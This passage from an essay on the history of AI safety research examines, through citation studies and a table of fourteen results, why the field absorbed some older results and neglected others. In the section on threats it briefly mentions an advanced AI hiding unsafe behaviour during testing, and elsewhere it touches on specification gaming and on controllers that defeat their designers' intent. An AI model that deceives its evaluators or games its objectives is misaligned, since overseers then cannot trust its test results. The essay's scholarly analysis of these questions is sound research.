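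"Disengaged" is a harsh label for some of these papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper on noisy training data gets the label just because its topic gave no reason to discuss ethics. The scores are also uncertain. The researchers' scores at first agreed only modestly with the model's (0.48 and 0.38 on the two scales, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

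Researchers normally cite mainly their own field. Machine learning, language processing and computer vision use much the same methods, yet *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) finds that researchers in these fields cite their own communities 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would if they chose papers at random. AI as a whole does draw on engineering. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) traces 20 per cent of the literature cited in AI and machine learning to disciplines such as control and electrical engineering.

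Navaie's July 2026 pilot study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for habits instead of citations. Navaie checked whether alignment researchers report how a system does in the worst case, as engineers in safety-critical fields do. Four of ten papers did. With so few papers, the true share could be anywhere from 17 to 69 per cent, and Navaie coded them alone. Three of the ten were about red-teaming and safety evaluation, where people attack a model to find its faults, so worst-case results are to be expected. None of the ten cited an independent check of its main claim.

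### What these searches leave out

All these studies of the safety field start from papers that already look like safety research. Roytburg and Miller searched for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "corrigibility". They then had a language model discard papers with a different main topic, including traditional software engineering. In a test, their keywords caught 68 of 75 known safety papers, but those papers came from the same surveys as the keywords. The 12 conferences they searched included none on control, robotics or formal verification, so they could not have found most work in those fields.

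In their earlier review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383 papers. They required words such as "safe" or "robust" and excluded any paper whose stated motivation did not include a need for safe AI. The second rule removes results from outside the safety field almost by definition. The 2026 study builds on the same collection and adds papers from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers, so it has the same gap.

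Doyle's 1978 note is an extreme case, since no list of safety terms would match its title or its three-word abstract.

Tracing citations instead of searching for keywords can find some of these results. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, grouped papers by their citation links and then looked for groups related to robustness, interpretability and reward learning. This method can find a control theory paper that never mentions AI if papers in those groups cite it. If none do, the paper ends up in another group, so the method misses results that safety researchers ignored.

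### The references in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

A reference list has the same limitation, but it shows what a paper's authors took from older fields, whatever those fields called it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has 170 references. The count below sorts them by journal or conference, or by subject where that is unclear. Works on the dangers of advanced AI and calls for AI safety research count as the safety field wherever they appeared. The 23 works that Amodei and colleagues themselves list under privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy form a separate group.

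| Origin of the cited work | References | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and other AI | 79 | 46% |
| The safety field | 29 | 17% |
| Privacy, fairness, security, transparency and policy | 23 | 14% |
| Statistics and economics | 17 | 10% |
| Robotics | 5 | 3% |
| Control theory | 4 | 2% |
| Operations research and optimisation | 4 | 2% |
| Formal verification | 3 | 2% |
| Other | 6 | 4% |

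The older fields in the lower half of the table, from statistics to formal verification, supply 33 references, slightly more than the safety field. The true number is probably higher, because Ng and Russell's paper on inverse reinforcement learning and a tutorial on conformal prediction both count as machine learning here based on where they were published. Someone else might sort a dozen entries differently, but the paper that did most to bring AI safety into machine learning clearly drew on older fields.

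"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" drew unevenly on work from other fields. Of its 33 references to such work, 24 appear in the sections on safe exploration and distributional shift. The section on distributional shift has 16 of the 17 references from statistics and economics, and in it Amodei and colleagues point out that econometricians had done most of the work on one promising approach. Another three references are in a closing list of related communities, and the remaining six cover all other topics, including reward hacking and side effects. None of the references cover reactive synthesis, vacuous satisfaction, voting theory or audits of recommender systems. This pattern fits Amodei and colleagues' judgement that less prior work existed on reward hacking and side effects, but it would look the same if the work existed and they hadn't found it.

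A citation can also be only a passing mention. Amodei and colleagues cite a textbook on H-infinity control only to remark that one idea about exploration seems related to it. Their 2016 reference list also includes the papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui on robust Markov decision processes, but two RLHF papers on robustness omitted them ten years later.

Recent reference lists can be much narrower. Roytburg and Miller's paper has 58 references, none of them from control theory, robotics, operations research or formal verification. The paper is about the gap between safety and ethics, so this is only weak evidence that safety researchers now read less widely.

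### Fourteen results to test the explanations on

A good explanation of why the safety field neglected some results should also predict which ones it took up. The next table lists fourteen results, whether each one assumes a known model of the system or its surroundings, and whether developers can use it directly as a training objective (a loss to reduce or a reward to increase). The last column lists people or works that belonged to both the safety field and the field the result came from.

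| Result | Verdict | Assumes a known model | Usable as a training objective | Go-between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | absorbed | no | yes | none known |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | absorbed | yes | yes | Russell |
| Safe reward shaping | absorbed | no | yes | Russell |
| Proper scoring rules | absorbed | no | yes | none known |
| Constrained decision processes | absorbed | yes | yes | none known |
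| Optimizer's curse | absorbed, later partly reinvented | no | no | Russell's textbook |
| Good regulator theorem | absorbed | no | no | none known |
| Formal verification | absorbed | yes | no | Barrett, Seshia |
| Safety filters | absorbed | yes | no | control researchers |
| Voting theory | mostly ignored until 2023, then absorbed | no | only recently | voting researchers |
| Mixed logit | ignored at first | no | yes | none known |
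| Doyle's counterexample | ignored as of 2025 | yes | no | none known |
| Internal model principle | ignored as of 2025 | yes | no | none known |
| Controllers that break assumptions | ignored as of 2020 | yes | no | none known |

These fourteen are not a random sample, and some entries are debatable. The table can count against an explanation, but it can't establish one.

### A different threat

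Safety researchers could defend their neglect of older work with this argument:

1. They were preparing for systems more capable than the people overseeing them, which might work against those people.
2. Older fields dealt with systems that don't try to defeat their tests.
3. Results about systems that don't resist are little help against systems that do.

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes the field as focused on catastrophes that threaten humanity's survival, a scale of concern that is unusual in engineering. Navaie compares alignment to aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but adds a difficulty that aviation largely lacks. An advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during testing, so passing a test could itself be a sign of deception. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that treating the subject as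 a branch of safety engineering would exclude philosophical work on catastrophic risk and on what alignment means, which has no counterpart in engineering.

The second premise is too strong. Robust planners assume an adversary, and auditors of housing discrimination kept their tests secret from landlords.

The cases also count against the third premise. Safety researchers adopted the Bradley–Terry model, which has nothing to do with hostile systems. They overlooked the work on controllers that win by breaking their assumptions, even though such a controller defeats its designers' intent much as a misaligned AI might. The argument fits formal verification best, since Tegmark and Omohundro valued proofs for holding however clever the AI is. Overall, the argument explains safety researchers' worries better than it explains which results they adopted.

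### Theorems that need a model

A second argument is that some results did not cross over because they were not useful to developers training networks on text. Doyle's engineer had equations for the aircraft, and synthesis tools need a formal requirement. These developers have neither, so theorems that assume them don't apply. Amodei and colleagues made a version of this argument in 2016, when they praised the verification of aircraft collision-avoidance systems but added that verifying modern machine learning systems was often not feasible.

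This is probably not the main reason, because results that assume a known model crossed almost as often as those that don't. Safety researchers absorbed, without a long period of neglect, four of the seven results in the table that assume a known model and five of the seven that don't. Voting theory and mixed logit need no model of the system, yet safety researchers ignored both for years.

The argument explains timing better. Researchers who applied reachability analysis to language models lacked the equations it normally uses, so they trained a network to predict which states lead to failure. The three results still ignored when last checked also assume a known model. Perrier disputes the premise, holding that control theory offers useful tools even for systems that are hard to formalise. That may be right, but Doyle's counterexample matters most for those systems.

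### Separate communities

People learn about results from colleagues, courses and the papers they review. If two groups share none of these, a theorem well known in one can be unknown in the other. In 2021 the safety field had no conference of its own and met in workshops at machine learning conferences, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021). Much of its discussion took place on forums that academics outside the field didn't read.

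Some advice within the field may have widened the gap. Casper wrote in 2023 that he had often heard interpretability researchers in the safety field advise junior colleagues to start projects instead of spending much time on the literature. This is one person's report about one area. The advice is partly sensible, since nobody learns research by reading alone, but juniors who follow it will know only the older results their mentors know.

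If this explanation is right, results should cross into the safety field when people do, and the table supports this. Safety researchers eventually absorbed all six results that had a go-between. Of the eight without one, they absorbed four and ignored four, at least at first. The pattern is partly circular, because a shared author counts as evidence of absorption. Voting theory is better evidence, because safety researchers mostly ignored it for six years, then took it up as people who had worked on voting moved into RLHF.

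Separation between fields is only part of the explanation, however. The Bradley–Terry model crossed because Christiano and colleagues read widely and cited what they found. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* also describes how the safety field borrowed from mechanism design, the part of game theory that deals with designing incentives to produce a desired outcome, even though economists were no closer to the field than control theorists were. Researchers also ignore colleagues in their own field, as most control theorists did when Rosenbrock and McMorran warned them about stability margins in 1971.

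### New words for old problems

LaCroix argues that aligning values is a special case of older problems of coordination among agents with different goals and information. If so, anyone who searches only for "alignment" will miss most of the relevant literature, because it was published under older names.

Inverse reinforcement learning, reward shaping and constrained decision processes all kept their names when they crossed into the safety field. The work on controllers that break their assumptions did not cross, and the term "specification gaming" never appears in it. These cases are consistent with shared names helping results to cross, but the names may instead be shared because the results crossed, since someone who takes an idea from a paper usually takes its name as well.

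A better test is to look for results that safety researchers missed even though both fields used the same name. Doyle's warning about LQG control is one example, since Perrier's paper uses LQG control by name but omits the warning. Voting theory is another, since few terms in social science are easier to search for than "voting". New names probably make neglect more likely, as Casper argued about interpretability, but results are also neglected without them.

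### Fields founded by outsiders

Some people think the field missed older results because of who started it. On this view, established researchers have too much to lose to start a strange new field, so young people and outsiders do it without having learned the older literature. Vernor Vinge, a professor and science fiction writer, published a widely read essay on superhuman AI in 1993 but didn't build a research field around it. The field was built by younger people such as Yudkowsky, who had no university position when he founded his institute in 2000.

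The general rule is doubtful. John von Neumann was one of the world's leading mathematicians when he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the founding book of game theory in 1944. The founders of modern cryptography included both a professor, Martin Hellman, and a student, Ralph Merkle.

The cases count against this explanation more directly. Forum writers, many of them outsiders, had taken up the optimizer's curse by 2011 and the good regulator theorem by 2021. Professional machine learning researchers wrote the paper that launched modern RLHF, and it left out econometrics and voting theory. The founders' successors also had years to find anything the founders had failed to read.

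### A conjecture about training objectives

Results may have crossed more easily when a developer could turn them into something to train on, though this is a conjecture that has not been properly tested. A machine learning researcher can fit a network with the Bradley–Terry model the same day they learn about it, and can use a Brier score by adding one term to the reward. Doyle's counterexample is a warning about a guarantee, so it gives the researcher nothing to run. Acting on it means measuring something that the training objective leaves out.

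In the table, five of the six results that work as training objectives crossed without long neglect, compared with four of the other eight. But a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if this property made no difference. Filling in the table also takes some judgment, since pessimism, for example, turns the lesson of the optimizer's curse into a penalty that developers can train on.

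The conjecture has clear exceptions in both directions. Mixed logit has a likelihood that developers could have maximised from the start of RLHF, but they didn't use it for years. Formal verification crossed without offering anything to train on. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report a pattern between safety and ethics that fits the conjecture a little better. About a quarter of the 59 papers that brought the two fields together involved reward modelling, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 dealt with robustness to attack, while a fifth of the disengaged papers did. But the interest in reward modelling could come from disagreement about whose values a reward should express, rather than from a preference for things to train on.

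In a fair test of the conjecture, one group would list older results without knowing which ones crossed into the safety field. A second group would judge whether each result can serve as a training objective, and a third would search the safety literature for it. If results that can serve as training objectives crossed only as often as those that can't, that would be evidence against the conjecture.

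### Neglect in the other direction

Researchers in older fields, including the theorists of performative prediction and, until 2023, many language researchers, have also ignored safety research. In the 2026 comparison, ethics papers were less likely to mention safety than safety papers were to mention ethics. They were also more than four times as likely to reject the other field's framing outright (1.48 against 0.34 per cent of papers).

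Methods often move between fields mainly in one direction. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* describes machine learning as steadily adopting methods from statistics, which adopts relatively few in return. Statisticians aren't necessarily neglecting machine learning, since they may have no use for, for example, a technique that makes a chatbot more polite.

Safety researchers had useful knowledge to offer in a few cases, such as the flawed driving rewards that Knox and colleagues found. A designer who had read about the bicycle that rode in circles might have checked for similar loopholes, though some of those rewards may predate Krakovna's public list of specification gaming.

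Some outside researchers have also paid attention, such as Virgo and colleagues, who discuss Wentworth's forum post. Roytburg and Miller presented their findings to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a new body whose conference brings safety and ethics researchers together. As of 2026, safety researchers and control theorists have no comparable meeting place.

### Whether the neglect cost anything

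Neglecting a result does harm only if someone makes a worse decision because of it. Neglect of Doyle's counterexample and the internal model principle has done almost no harm by this standard. No developer is known to have built Perrier's controller, so missing Doyle's counterexample has only left an argument that gives a false sense of security. Missing the internal model principle left a theorem about agents less complete than it could have been.

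Safety researchers also lost little by neglecting the optimizer's curse, because it doesn't predict the eventual fall in quality that Gao and his colleagues found in experiments.

The neglect of voting theory is more serious because developers were pooling people's preferences to train chatbots during those years. Someone who knew the theory would have recorded the raters' disagreements, which is easy to do while the raters are working. If a developer kept only the pooled data, no later method can recover those disagreements. However, nobody has shown that a deployed model behaved worse as a result.

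The clearest small harm is in software for AI agents. Anyone who looked for vacuous passes, as the IBM group did, would have tried an empty file on the checks that Bhardwaj and colleagues examined, and caught some of the faults before release. But the people who missed the faults were software engineers, not safety researchers, and nobody knows how many bad results the checks let through in practice.

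Neglect can also have benefits. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that separate communities can pursue independent lines of inquiry, which a forced merger would dilute. They also warn that communities working side by side rediscover each other's ideas without learning from them. They measure neither effect. Merton pointed out that a second discovery helps confirm the first. This is more relevant in a field with so little independent checking, but only if someone notices that the two results match.

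The most consequential omission may be Chow's rule for when a machine should decline to answer. If the designers of language-model benchmarks had deducted a point for each wrong answer from the beginning, developers competing for high scores would have had a reason years earlier to train models to admit ignorance, and people might have seen fewer confident falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues' experiment supports this in part, because that penalty made abstaining worthwhile for all four models.

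Most benchmark designers work outside the safety field, so safety researchers are only partly to blame. The designers had probably also met the idea before, since many of them had probably sat an exam that deducted marks for wrong answers. They may have preferred accuracy because it is simple to calculate and easy to compare between models, in which case reading Chow would not have changed their minds.
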